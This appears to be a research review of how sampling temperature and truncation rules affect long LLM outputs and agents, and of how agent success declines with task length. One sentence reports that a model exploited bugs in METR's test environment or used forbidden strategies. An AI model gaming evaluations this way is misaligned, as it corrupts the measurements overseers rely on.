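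In the table, the top-nσ agents' solve rate rises with temperature from 36% to 51%, but on the new issues the 9-billion-parameter model solved 46% at both temperatures. Part of the original gain may come from the step limit. Agents with the tighter rules submitted a patch in 71 to 86% of runs at temperature 1 and in 92 to 100% at the higher temperatures. The rate was lower at temperature 1 because some agents ran out of steps.

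The failures came from malformed commands. At temperature 1.5, the controlling program couldn't parse an average of 15 commands per run from agents using top-k, 6.6 from those using top-p, and 0.08 from those using top-nσ. At temperature 2, the program ended the failing agents' runs after three to nine steps, too early to show whether they could reason well about the bug. Such an agent's error-incoherence would be zero, no matter how much its commands varied.

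Another experiment shows that a small change in sampling can break an agent. Roush and colleagues changed top-nσ so that it always kept at least two tokens, even where it would normally keep one. In forced stories at temperature 2, loops fell from 75% of the texts to 2%, and quality held steady. The same change hurt coding agents, since the second most likely token is usually wrong in places like the middle of a file path. The agents solved only 42% of issues at temperature 1.5 and 22% at temperature 2, and malformed commands at temperature 2 rose from 0.06 to 9.6 per run.

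Gemma-4-31B was an exception, solving about half of its issues at temperature 1.5 under every rule. This may be because its candidate sets stayed small. When it wrote stories at that temperature, top-p kept a median of one token, compared with 28,000 to 143,000 for three other models. Roush and colleagues suspect that the cause is a function in Gemma's last layer that limits how extreme the logits can get, but they did not isolate its effect. Gerstmayr and colleagues also found Gemma 4 unusually stable, at temperatures up to 1. A temperature that breaks one model can therefore be harmless to another, and the clear SWE-bench results all come from one model family and one controlling program. The team did not test closed models because it could not control their samplers.

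### Long stories, long reasoning and long inputs

Roush and colleagues had an AI judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, score 1,500-token passages of the ten models' forced 16,000-token stories from 1 to 10 to see where they went wrong. At temperature 2, the first passage already scored 1.0 with top-p. With top-nσ, scores fell from 5.1 at the start to 2.4 at the end, almost the same as at temperature 1, where they fell from 5.2 to 2.5.

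Quality halved even at temperature 1, including under top-p and min-p. Choosing a better sampler doesn't prevent this decline, so it needs another explanation. Part of it comes from the test itself. When the models could stop and the program then asked them to continue, the last passages at temperature 1 scored between 3.8 and 4.5.

The scores are less reliable because the judge, gpt-oss-120b, was also one of the ten writers and no people rated the texts. Scores from a second AI judge, made by another developer, closely matched the first judge's on the averages for each rule and temperature (a rank correlation of 0.92) and less closely on single passages (0.74). The gap between 1.0 and 5.1 is far too large for these weaknesses to matter, but differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

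On tasks with checkable answers, a smaller increase in temperature is enough to reduce accuracy. Six models in thinking mode attempted problems from recent mathematics competitions. With top-p 0.95, they solved 37.5% at temperature 1 and 27.4% at 1.3. With top-nσ, they solved 39.6% and 40.2% at the same temperatures. Greedy decoding solved only 30.6% of these problems, so top-nσ is not equivalent to it, even though top-nσ often keeps a single token. Across the study's two sets of mathematics problems, 50 to 61% of greedy reasoning chains ended in a loop, compared with 3 to 21% for top-nσ.

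Without truncation, long outputs get somewhat worse even within the ordinary temperature range. LongProc is a benchmark of long structured outputs, such as tables made from web pages, scored by fixed rules. When six models sampled from the whole vocabulary, their average score fell from 28.6% at temperature 0.7 to 22.7% at 1 and 2.7% at 1.5. With top-p, the average fell less between 0.7 and 1, from 31.1% to 29.1%, but dropped to 13.4% at 1.5.

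Long inputs may also make a high temperature more harmful. In one test, researchers hid 16 pairs of keys and values in the text of novels and asked for each value. At temperature 1, the sampling rules did about equally well at every length. At temperature 1.5 and a length of one million tokens, P-less retrieved 78% of the values, top-nσ 75%, min-p 73%, top-p 59% and sampling without truncation 48%. The answers are short, so accumulated bad draws can't be the main cause. Roush and colleagues point instead to growing uncertainty. The entropy of the first answer token rose from 0.02 at 8,000 tokens to 0.37 at one million, roughly equivalent to a rise from 1.02 to 1.45 equally likely options. When the model is less certain, the right digit has a smaller lead, so flattening the distribution with a higher temperature produces more wrong answers.

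Another test, in which models continued novels after reading 2,000 to 128,000 tokens, did not show this effect of input length. At temperature 1.6, the rules that exclude the tail scored about 1.5 points higher than the others at every length. The team concludes that output length matters and input length has no measurable effect, but this doesn't fit well with its own retrieval results. Perhaps input length matters mainly when the model must recover one exact item from the text.

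### Choosing the candidate set before applying the temperature

Across 133 combinations of rule, setting and temperature, those that typically kept more tokens tended to produce text that the judge rated worse (rank correlation −0.77). This correlation alone doesn't show that the extra tokens make the text worse, because a higher temperature both enlarges the set of kept tokens and flattens the probabilities within it, and either change could be responsible.

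Temperature is usually applied before the candidate set is chosen, so raising it flattens the probabilities and can also let new tokens into the set. Roush and colleagues separated these two effects by reversing the order. They chose the candidate set from the probabilities at temperature 1, then applied the higher temperature to the tokens in it. This still flattened the probabilities, but no new token could enter. Four models wrote 8,000-token texts this way, which the AI judge scored as before.

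| Truncation rule | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2, applied first | Temperature 2, applied last | Temperature 3, applied last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-p 0.1 | 4.6 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| P-less | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| Top-H 0.4 | 4.2 | 1.3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Top-p 0.9 | 4.7 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Top-k 50 | 4.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

With min-p, P-less and Top-H, the loss disappears, even at temperature 3. Flattening the probabilities did no visible harm to the texts these methods produced, so the damage at high temperature must have come from the extra tokens that flattening added to the sampling pool.

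Top-p recovers only in part when applied before temperature, because the set of tokens it keeps at temperature 1 is sometimes large. The median is 2 tokens but the mean is 73, since top-p keeps many unlikely tokens whenever the model spreads probability widely. Raising the temperature afterwards makes those tokens more likely. The order can't matter for top-k, because temperature never changes which 50 tokens rank highest. Top-k's equal scores in both orders at temperature 2 are a useful check on the method, and its failure shows that a set of constant size can still include too many unlikely tokens.

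The result does not depend on the judge. On LongProc, with two Qwen3.5 models, applying temperature after truncation raised the score from 15% to 25% for min-p at temperature 2, and from 1% to 25% for top-p 0.95 at temperature 1.5. La Rosa independently found the same for short answers. With top-p 0.95 at temperature 1.3, Llama-3.1-8B answered 16% of questions correctly when temperature came first and 37.5% when truncation came first. At temperatures 0.7 and 1, the order changed accuracy by at most 4 points on the seven models in La Rosa's main comparison.

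Above temperature 1, settings such as "temperature 1.5, top-p 0.95" do not fully describe how a model samples, because the result also depends on whether the software applies temperature or top-p first. A user who moves a model from vLLM to llama.cpp may reverse that order without changing either setting.

### Where the trouble starts

Most default temperatures lie between 0.6 and 1, so results at temperature 2 concern few real users. How far users can raise the temperature above the default before outputs break down matters more in practice. La Rosa tested thirteen open-weight models with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters at temperatures 0.7, 1 and 1.3, with thinking mode off. The tasks were GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MMLU-Pro, a ten-option multiple-choice exam on which the models reason for about twice as long.

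Without truncation, six of the thirteen models lost 17 to 38 points on MMLU-Pro when the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, and the other seven lost at most 10. Only two models, both from the Llama family, lost heavily on GSM8K, where answers are shorter. This fits the idea that length multiplies the risk of breaking down. Three of the models were also tested at temperatures up to 2, with these accuracies on MMLU-Pro.

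| Model | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 38% | 10% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65% | 66% | 58% | 25% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 63% | 65% | 60% | 24% | 0% |

Random guessing would score 10%, but the scores reach zero because the models no longer give an answer. In the six fragile models, the share of responses that ran to the length limit or contained no readable answer rose by 26 to 78 percentage points between temperatures 0.7 and 1.3, while the share of wrong answers stayed flat or fell. An AI system labelled a sample of the responses without being shown their temperature. Among Llama-3.1-8B's sampled responses that hit the limit, all eight at 1.3 were degenerate, while all eight at 0.7 were sensible reasoning cut off by the limit. In these tests, higher temperature made responses degenerate more often, but it didn't make the models more likely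 to reason clearly towards a wrong answer.

Training affects how fragile a model is. Hermes-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B start from the same base model but were trained differently after that, and Hermes lost 19 points while Llama lost 38. La Rosa can't say which part of the training causes the difference.

Truncation clearly helped only where performance had dropped. At temperature 1.3, all four rules tested (top-k, top-p, min-p and top-nσ) improved the fragile models. At temperatures 0.7 and 1, no rule clearly improved on sampling without truncation for the six robust models in that comparison. The largest gain observed was 3.3 points, though the statistical analysis can't exclude a true gain of up to 9 points.

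La Rosa also concludes that twelve of the thirteen models keep their accuracy at temperature 1, with Llama-3.1-8B as the only exception. That count is uncertain, partly because Hermes-3 lost about 11 points between 0.7 and 1 in one run and none in another. Each task also had only 50 questions, and all 50 from MMLU-Pro were about business, although a broader set gave similar results for three models. With thinking mode on, Qwen3-8B lost 10 points on MMLU-Pro between 0.7 and 1.3 in a small check of 25 questions, compared with about 3 points with it off. Together with the drop on competition mathematics at 1.3, this suggests that long reasoning tolerates a smaller increase above the default temperature than short answers do.

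### The dispute over min-p

Researchers disagree sharply about whether the truncation rule matters, and some of them have a stake in the answer. *Turning Up the Heat*, the min-p paper, shares three of its six authors (Roush, Nguyen and Shwartz-Ziv) with the 2026 study of long outputs. Thoughtworks, a technology company, funded that study and employs Roush. In *Min-p sampling for LLMs*, Thoughtworks calls itself the first organization to use min-p in client work.

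The min-p paper was among the highest-rated submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. It claimed that min-p produced better and more varied text than other samplers. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalyzed its data and disagreed on nearly every point. People had rated three samplers, but the paper left out the scores for sampling without truncation, a third of the total. The critics ran twelve tests of whether min-p beat another sampler on quality or diversity. Five were significant at the 5% level before correcting for the number of tests, and one was significant after. They also found that, in a comparison with an AI judge, the paper reported the higher of two scores for min-p and the lower of two for top-p. The min-p researchers withdrew a claim that 54,000 software projects used min-p after they couldn't substantiate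 it.

The critics then ran their own comparison on GSM8K, testing nine models in two versions each at 31 temperatures from 0 to 3 and tuning every sampler equally. In a blog post on the critique, Schaeffer reports that the sampler made little difference for 15 of the 18 models and that top-p did better on the other three. In a repeat with a different prompt format, min-p did better on two models.

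In response to criticism, *Turning Up the Heat* added a new human study and the missing scores. It now says min-p's advantage over top-p is clearest at higher temperatures, though its conclusion still says that min-p consistently outperforms existing methods. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the new study again shows no benefit for anyone who wants the best text, because min-p led only under conditions where all the scores were lower.

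The new study also applied the temperature before truncating, whereas the first study truncated first. Given the later experiment on order, the first study was a poor test of truncation rules at high temperature, since raising the temperature could not enlarge the candidate sets. The order doesn't explain all of the first study's results, though. Its raters saw no significant difference in quality between min-p and sampling without truncation at temperature 2, which is hard to reconcile with the incoherent text that Roush and colleagues got from untruncated sampling at the same temperature.

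Still, the two sides' benchmark results are compatible. Schaeffer and colleagues compared the best score that each sampler could reach, and a sampler that fails at temperature 2 can reach its best score at 0.7. They accept that min-p may sometimes help at higher temperatures, though they found overall performance worse there. The only result that stayed significant after their correction was for quality at temperature 3, in a comparison of min-p with sampling without truncation. Roush and colleagues compared samplers at the same temperature and found large differences only above 1. In their tests at temperature 2, min-p also did much worse than a rule from a different team, solving 16% of issues against 51%.

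Neither side has shown that a high temperature makes the output better. With top-nσ, scores on WritingBench, a set of 555 writing tasks, were 6.9 out of 10 at both temperatures 1 and 2. These scores measure only quality, so a writer who wants more varied drafts might still prefer the higher setting.

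## Do small errors add up over a long chain of steps?

The arithmetic that makes a stray token likely in a long text applies to mistakes of any kind. If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the other steps, and one error ruins the run because nothing repairs it, a run of $t$ steps succeeds with probability $p^t$. With 99% accuracy per step, the agent completes 90% of 10-step tasks, 37% of 100-step tasks and 0.004% of 1,000-step tasks.

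The horizon length is the number of steps at which the success rate falls to a stated level, usually 50%. Setting $p^H = 0.5$ and taking logarithms of both sides gives

$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

| Accuracy per step | Horizon length |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps |
| 99% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps |

When errors are rare, $\ln p$ is close to minus the error rate, so the horizon is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. An agent with a tenth of the error rate therefore has a horizon about ten times as long.

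In 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used this formula to argue against autoregressive models, which generate each token from the tokens before it. If every token has a chance $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$, which shrinks exponentially as $n$ grows. LeCun concluded that only a major redesign could fix this.

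How much this matters depends on the size of $e$ and on whether a bad token is fatal. Reasoning models solve many competition problems despite their long chains of thought. If a model reaches the right answer in 37% of its 20,000-token chains, the formula implies a fatal error in about 1 token in 20,000. Either the models rarely produce bad tokens, or most of their bad tokens do no lasting harm.

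Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from similar assumptions but draw a more optimistic conclusion. To double its horizon from 64 steps to 128, a model has to raise its accuracy per step from 98.9% to 99.5%. The next two doublings take it to 99.7% and 99.9%. A benchmark of single steps would show smaller and smaller gains, while the length of task the model can finish kept doubling. Both views use the same formula but differ on whether the error rate can keep falling.

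### Repairs, unimportant steps and clustered failures

None of the formula's assumptions holds exactly. Agents repair some errors, for example when a failing test or an error message reveals one in time. But if they repair errors at a constant rate, the horizon gets longer and the chance of success still falls exponentially with the number of steps. If an agent errs in 1% of steps and fixes 90% of its errors, 0.1% of steps are fatal, and the horizon grows from 69 steps to 693. The decline would stop being exponential only if the agent became better at avoiding or fixing errors as the run went on.

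Models seem to have become better at correcting their mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) compared transcripts of a 2023 version of GPT-4 with those of a newer model. The newer model adapted to its mistakes much more often, while GPT-4 tended to repeat failed actions.

Steps also differ in importance. If only 20 of 1,000 steps can ruin a task, 99% accuracy per step gives an 82% chance of success, compared with 0.004% if every step can ruin it. Ignoring this difference is probably the biggest weakness of LeCun's argument when applied to tokens, because a sentence usually has many acceptable continuations and few tokens decide whether an answer is right. The argument is stronger for shell commands, where an error is more likely to cause failure.

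Errors also cluster within a run, since one mistake often leads to more. For a given average error rate, this clustering makes long tasks fail less often than $p^t$ predicts, because further mistakes in a run that has already failed don't lower the success rate. Suppose 100-step runs average one error each. If the errors are independent, 37% of runs contain none. If errors always come in bursts of ten, only about one run in ten has a burst, and the other 90% contain no errors.

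Success falls faster than $p^t$ when the chance of a first fatal error rises over the run. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running sum of numbers from a list and found that accuracy fell as the run went on, partly because the models' earlier mistakes made new ones more likely. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step but had usually made a mistake within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy, it would have had about a 50% chance of completing 69 turns without a mistake.

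Clustering across tasks has a different effect. Suppose each task has a constant failure rate, but the chance of success halves with every hour of length for half of the tasks and every four hours for the rest. The table compares the pooled success rate with a constant-rate curve through the first pooled value.

| Task length | Pooled success rate | Constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 67% | 67% |
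| 2 hours | 48% | 45% |
| 4 hours | 28% | 20% |
| 8 hours | 13% | 4% |

The pooled rate falls more slowly, even though the constant-rate model is exactly right for each task. Most successes on the longer tasks come from the easier kind, so the agent appears to become more reliable as it goes on.

### Do agents have a half-life?

The best-known measurements of how success rates change with task length come from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. METR defines a task's length as the time a human expert needs to complete it. It fits a curve to an agent's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths, and reports the length at which the fitted success rate is 50%, called the agent's time horizon. The time horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, and agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people.

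In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that a constant failure rate could explain METR's results. In survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail, the hazard is the chance of failing in the next moment. If an agent's hazard is the same for every minute a human would need to do the task, its success rate falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% time horizon is its half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would then have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

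If the hypothesis is right, the 80% horizon should be $\ln 0.8/\ln 0.5 \approx 0.32$ times the 50% horizon, and the 90% and 99% horizons should be about a seventh and a seventieth of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model METR had tested at the time, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to 0.32 given the noise. He also drew exponential curves through METR's data and judged that they fitted about as well as METR's own curve, which has one more parameter, but he ran no formal test.

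Even then, humans did not fit the constant-hazard pattern. They succeeded on about 50% of tasks that took 1.5 hours. At 12 hours, which is eight half-lives, a constant hazard predicts a success rate of about 0.4%, but the actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the data mix people of different ability.

Later figures for AI models also differ from the prediction. METR's paper puts the 80% horizons at a quarter to a sixth of the 50% horizons, where a constant hazard would give a third. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a wider gap for that model, with horizons of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, where a constant hazard would give about 93 minutes at 80%. Compared with a constant-hazard curve through the same 50% point, these models do worse on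 short tasks and better on long ones, so their success rate declines more slowly as tasks get longer.

Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026, after fits of a more flexible curve, the Weibull, to METR's data. In a Weibull curve the success rate on tasks of length $t$ is

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^{\kappa}}$$

where $s$ sets the scale. The hazard is constant if $\kappa = 1$, falls with length if $\kappa$ is below 1 and rises if it is above. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, reports that $\kappa$ was significantly below 1 for every model, at around 0.6 for most of them, and about 0.37 for humans. It hardly changed as models improved. Newer models had a lower hazard at every length, but it declined with length in much the same way.

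*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers a rival account that doesn't rely on a chain of steps. It treats a task's length as a rating of its difficulty, similar to a chess player's rating. In the simplest version, a model with a 50% horizon of $h$ succeeds on a task of length $t$ with probability $h/(h+t)$. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is then exactly a quarter of its 50% horizon, which fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost perfectly. If this account is right, models fail more often on long tasks because those tasks are harder, and the failures need not come from small errors that add up.

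The accounts differ most when tasks require high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, they give these horizons at higher success rates.

| Account | 80% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 193 minutes | 91 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Weibull, $\kappa = 0.6$ | 91 minutes | 26 minutes | 31 seconds |
| Difficulty rating, simplest version | 150 minutes | 67 minutes | 6 minutes |

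Ord notes that when fitted to METR's data, the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon (the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time) one-twentieth as long as METR's own curve does, and that the data can't show which curve is right.

It's also unclear whether the falling hazard describes what happens during a run. Ord pointed out in 2025 that a mixture of easier and harder tasks would produce the same pattern, and METR's data contain such a mixture. METR runs each task six times. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task had been a coin flip, only 3% would have had the same result in all six runs.

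Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that more data of the same kind can't resolve this ambiguity. If the success curve is shallow enough, as it is for most models, it fits a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. Repeated runs help distinguish these cases. If the hazard is constant, the chance that two runs of a task both succeed equals the chance that one run of a task twice as long succeeds, because the total exposure to failure is the same. If the hazard rises during a task, the single task with the same chance of success is less than twice as long, because its later minutes carry a higher risk of failure.

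Zhao applied this test to METR's data for models with horizons of at least 100 minutes. The equivalent task was typically about 1.3 times as long in METR's older data release and 1.4 times as long in the newer one, which points to a rising hazard. The older release supports this for all five such models it includes, even when Zhao compared only runs that started at different times to rule out agreement caused by a shared technical fault. In the newer release, Zhao could make that stricter comparison for five models, and it supported a rising hazard for three. When Zhao kept only tasks that METR had timed with real people, the results were unclear for all ten models in the newer release.

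No model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. But the test assumes that an eight-hour task starts out like a one-hour task and only lasts longer. If longer tasks are also harder from the first minute, the same numbers could arise without any change in the hazard during a run. METR's data therefore show that success declines more slowly across the whole set of tasks than a constant hazard predicts, but they don't show whether the hazard changes during a single task.

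### How long the horizons are now

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's horizons as about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at about 16 hours and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate a horizon, METR needs tasks that the agent usually fails, and it is running out of them. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in its January release take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026).

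The length of the tasks is uncertain. METR (2026) estimated in March that the 50% horizons of the best models may need to be cut by about 30% to correct for errors in the human completion times, though it could not rule out a cut of anywhere from 0 to 60%. Cheating also makes horizons harder to measure. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the test environment or used forbidden strategies more often than any public model that METR (2026) had tested with the same controlling program, and its horizon depends heavily on how METR counts those runs.

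METR published a capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives a second-hand account of it, citing the news site The Information. According to Faisal, the update includes longer tasks, models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

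Horizons for software tasks don't carry over to other work. In a January note, METR (2026) cited an earlier follow-up study in which horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when models had to operate a computer by looking at the screen. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's charts with data from inside AI companies. Mythos Preview reached an 80% horizon of 4 hours on METR's tasks, but on real work the 80% horizon was about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes the essay's own adjustment for flawed tasks. *Misplaced panic over AI progress* objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar for work that has to be reliable.

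### Counting the steps directly

Human hours are only a rough stand-in for steps, so METR's data can't test $p^t$ directly. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) used artificial tasks in which the number of steps is known exactly. In 10,664 runs, nine models, from Llama-3.2-1B to DeepSeek-V3, kept account balances, tracked a variable through a series of assignments, edited a short string or used a tool to follow a hidden chain of links.

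There were 36 curves of success against length, one for each model on each kind of task. Mittal tested whether each curve was best fitted by an exponential, a straight line or a cliff, where success stays high up to some length and then collapses. The exponential fitted best in 28 cases. Among the account, variable and string tasks, success decayed most slowly for tracking a variable and fastest for editing a string. This would be expected if steps differ in importance, because a model tracking a variable can ignore distractors, while every edit to a string changes the input to the next edit.

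Success fell most sharply on the tool-use task, where the decline looks less like constant-rate decay. The next table compares four models' actual success rates at 16 steps with the constant-rate prediction, which is the square of each model's success rate at 8 steps.

| Model | Success at 8 steps | Predicted at 16 | Observed at 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87% | 76% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67% | 45% | 27% |
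| Llama-3.3-70B | 67% | 45% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20% | 4% | 7% |

Success rates for the three larger models fell faster than a constant error rate per step predicts, and Qwen2.5-72B's dropped sharply after a perfect score at 4 steps. All the success rates are multiples of one fifteenth, so each is probably based on only 15 runs. That is too few to conclude much from DeepSeek-V3's shortfall, but chance can't explain a drop to 13% where the prediction is 76%. These are also older or smaller models, and current agents routinely take far more than 16 steps.

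Mittal gives another reason to think that decay accelerates. In long runs, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third. However, agents rarely recovered after an error, which weakens this evidence. If a step counts as wrong whenever it inherits a wrong value, average accuracy falls as more runs contain an error, even when the chance of a first error stays constant.

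The study also tried to separate the effect of the number of steps from that of text length. Shortening the history the model could see made success fall faster as tasks got longer, and giving all the instructions in one message made little difference to the rate of decline. Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decay, rather than the length of the text. The result with shortened history doesn't quite establish that, since the model may have lost information it needed. Mittal's projections to other benchmarks are best ignored, because they put success on an 8-step task at 42% with 61% accuracy per step, when $0.61^8$ is about 2%.

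### Ten models on tasks from minutes to hours

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested models on more realistic tasks. The 396 tasks covered software engineering, web research and document processing, and were divided into four groups by how long a person would need to complete them. Ten open-weight models attempted each task three times with each of two controlling programs, at temperature 0.7, for a total of 23,392 runs.

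With the standard controlling program, the average success rate was 76% on tasks of up to 5 minutes, 60% on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, 51% on tasks of 30 to 120 minutes and 52% on longer ones. Khanal and colleagues conclude that reliability falls faster than it would at a constant failure rate. They base this on two of the weaker models and treat the 30-to-120-minute tasks as four times as long as the shortest ones. The result changes when the same calculation includes the other models.

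| Model | Up to 5 minutes | Predicted for 30–120 minutes | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 93% | 74% | 85% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 74% | 30% | 63% |
| Qwen3 30B | 76% | 33% | 22% |
| Mistral Nemo | 54% | 8% | 12% |
| Average of all ten | 76% | 34% | 51% |

Eight of the ten models did better than the prediction, so decay was mostly slower than a constant rate would produce. The gap is larger when task length is measured in human minutes, because a 30-minute task is at least six times as long as a 5-minute one. As with METR's data, a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce this result even if reliability didn't change during a run.

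Khanal and colleagues attribute the faster decay they see to errors that persist. But the constant-rate model already assumes that agents never recover from an error, so persistent errors can't push the success rate below what the model predicts.

How much performance falls on longer tasks depends on the kind of work. The study also gives partial credit for completed subtasks. From the shortest to the longest tasks, this score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need just 4 to 8 tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task of the same length. Document scores may therefore have fallen so little only because the number of steps hardly grew.

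Khanal and colleagues test whether long tasks make results more variable by dividing the variance of success rates on the two longer groups of tasks by the variance on the two shorter ones. The four strongest models scored between 2.4 and 2.6, and the weakest, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 0.26. The team calls high values a sign of capability. Most of the pattern follows from the average success rates alone, because the variance of a yes-or-no result is $p(1-p)$, which is largest at 50%. MiniMax M2.5's success rate fell from 94% on the shorter tasks to 83% on the longer ones. By this formula, that drop would multiply the variance by 2.4, and the measured factor was 2.6. The variance is also taken across tasks, so the measure doesn't show whether repeated runs disagree. A model that solved the same tasks and failed the same ones in every run could score just as high.

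The study's third measure detects "meltdowns", in which an agent stops making sensible progress and starts to loop, contradict itself or invent tool results. It flags a run when the entropy of the last five tool calls has risen and is above 1.711 bits, meaning that the calls are unusually varied. On the longest tasks, DeepSeek V3 melted down in 19% of runs and MiniMax M2.5 in 13%, although they were two of the best models. No other model did so in more than 4% of runs. Khanal and colleagues suggest that stronger models try more ambitious strategies, which sometimes end in meltdowns.

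A simpler explanation is that the measure detects ordinary work. Among five calls, the entropy exceeds 1.711 bits exactly when the agent has used at least four different tools. An agent that lists a folder, reads a file, edits it and runs the tests would exceed this threshold. An agent stuck in a loop, calling one tool repeatedly, has an entropy of zero, so the measure would not detect it.

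## Why does the error rate rise as a run goes on?

Models that repeat one simple step many times usually get worse at it, even when the hundredth step is no harder than the first. The formula $p^t$ doesn't capture this decline because it gives every step the same chance of error. The decline could come from the growing length of the text, the mistakes the model has already written into it, or both.

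### Errors that lead to unfamiliar situations

Robotics researchers studied a version of this problem before large language models existed. In imitation learning, a program learns to act by copying an expert. Suppose a program learns to steer from recordings of a good driver. The recordings contain few examples of a car at the edge of the road, because good drivers rarely go there. If a small error takes the car to the edge, the program has little to copy and is likely to make another error.

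Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the guarantee on such a program's performance weakens with the square of the task's length. Suppose the program errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step in familiar situations and, in the worst case, gets every step wrong after its first error. An error at step $t$ of a $T$-step run then spoils $T-t+1$ steps, so the expected number of wrong steps is at most

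$$\epsilon\sum_{t=1}^{T}(T-t+1) = \frac{\epsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.001$, this gives an average of about 5 wrong steps in a 100-step run and 20 in a 200-step run. If errors had no effect on later steps, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

In this worst case, the number of wrong steps grows with the square of the run's length, but the share of flawless runs still follows $p^t$. A run with no errors so far has the same 0.1% chance of a first error at every step. The error rate averaged over all runs rises only because more of them have already gone wrong.

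Quadratic growth is also avoidable. If the program can get back on course after a bad step or two, the number of errors grows roughly in proportion to length. Ross and Bagnell proposed training over several rounds of interaction, which trains the program on the situations its own actions lead to. In later methods of this kind, the expert shows what to do in those situations, and errors are guaranteed to grow at most linearly with length.

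In language modelling, the same problem is called exposure bias. During basic training, a model predicts the next token of existing text, so it never has to continue from its own mistakes. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) applies this argument to factual errors in long texts and claims that models have no mechanism for detecting or correcting the resulting drift. This claim is too strong for current models, because developers now also use reinforcement learning. In that training, a model produces whole attempts and is rewarded for the successful ones, so it does encounter its own errors. Sinha and colleagues trace this remedy to a 2015 proposal by Ranzato and colleagues. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much a model's mistakes still affect its later work.

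### Planting errors in the history

Repetition is almost the only difficulty in the running-sum task of Sinha and colleagues. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. Each turn names one word, and the model has to look up its number, add it to the running total and reply with only the new total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct replies are 88 and 57. The prompt supplies the necessary knowledge and the plan, so the model doesn't need its own.

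Of the seven models in the main test, all but the two smallest, with 4 billion parameters each, were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, usually made a mistake within 15 turns. Models stayed almost perfect over long runs when they only looked up numbers or only added pairs of them, so neither task alone explains the errors. When the prompt gave the numbers directly and the models only had to keep a running total, accuracy declined slowly. Models seem to have trouble carrying a total forward while also doing something else.

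Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy fell over the run even when they scored each turn by whether the new total followed correctly from the model's own previous total. This scoring avoids the weakness in Mittal's per-step accuracy figures because an inherited wrong total doesn't count as a new mistake.

To find out why the error rate rises, the team replaced the earlier replies in the models' history with artificial ones in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If all the earlier replies are right, any decline in accuracy since the first turn must come from length. Any further decline when more of the replies are wrong must come from the errors, since the length stays the same.

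Both kinds of decline occurred. Sinha and colleagues call the effect of the errors self-conditioning and attribute it to how models learn. A model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will tend to continue a list of wrong sums with another wrong sum. The same tendency is useful when a prompt contains good examples.

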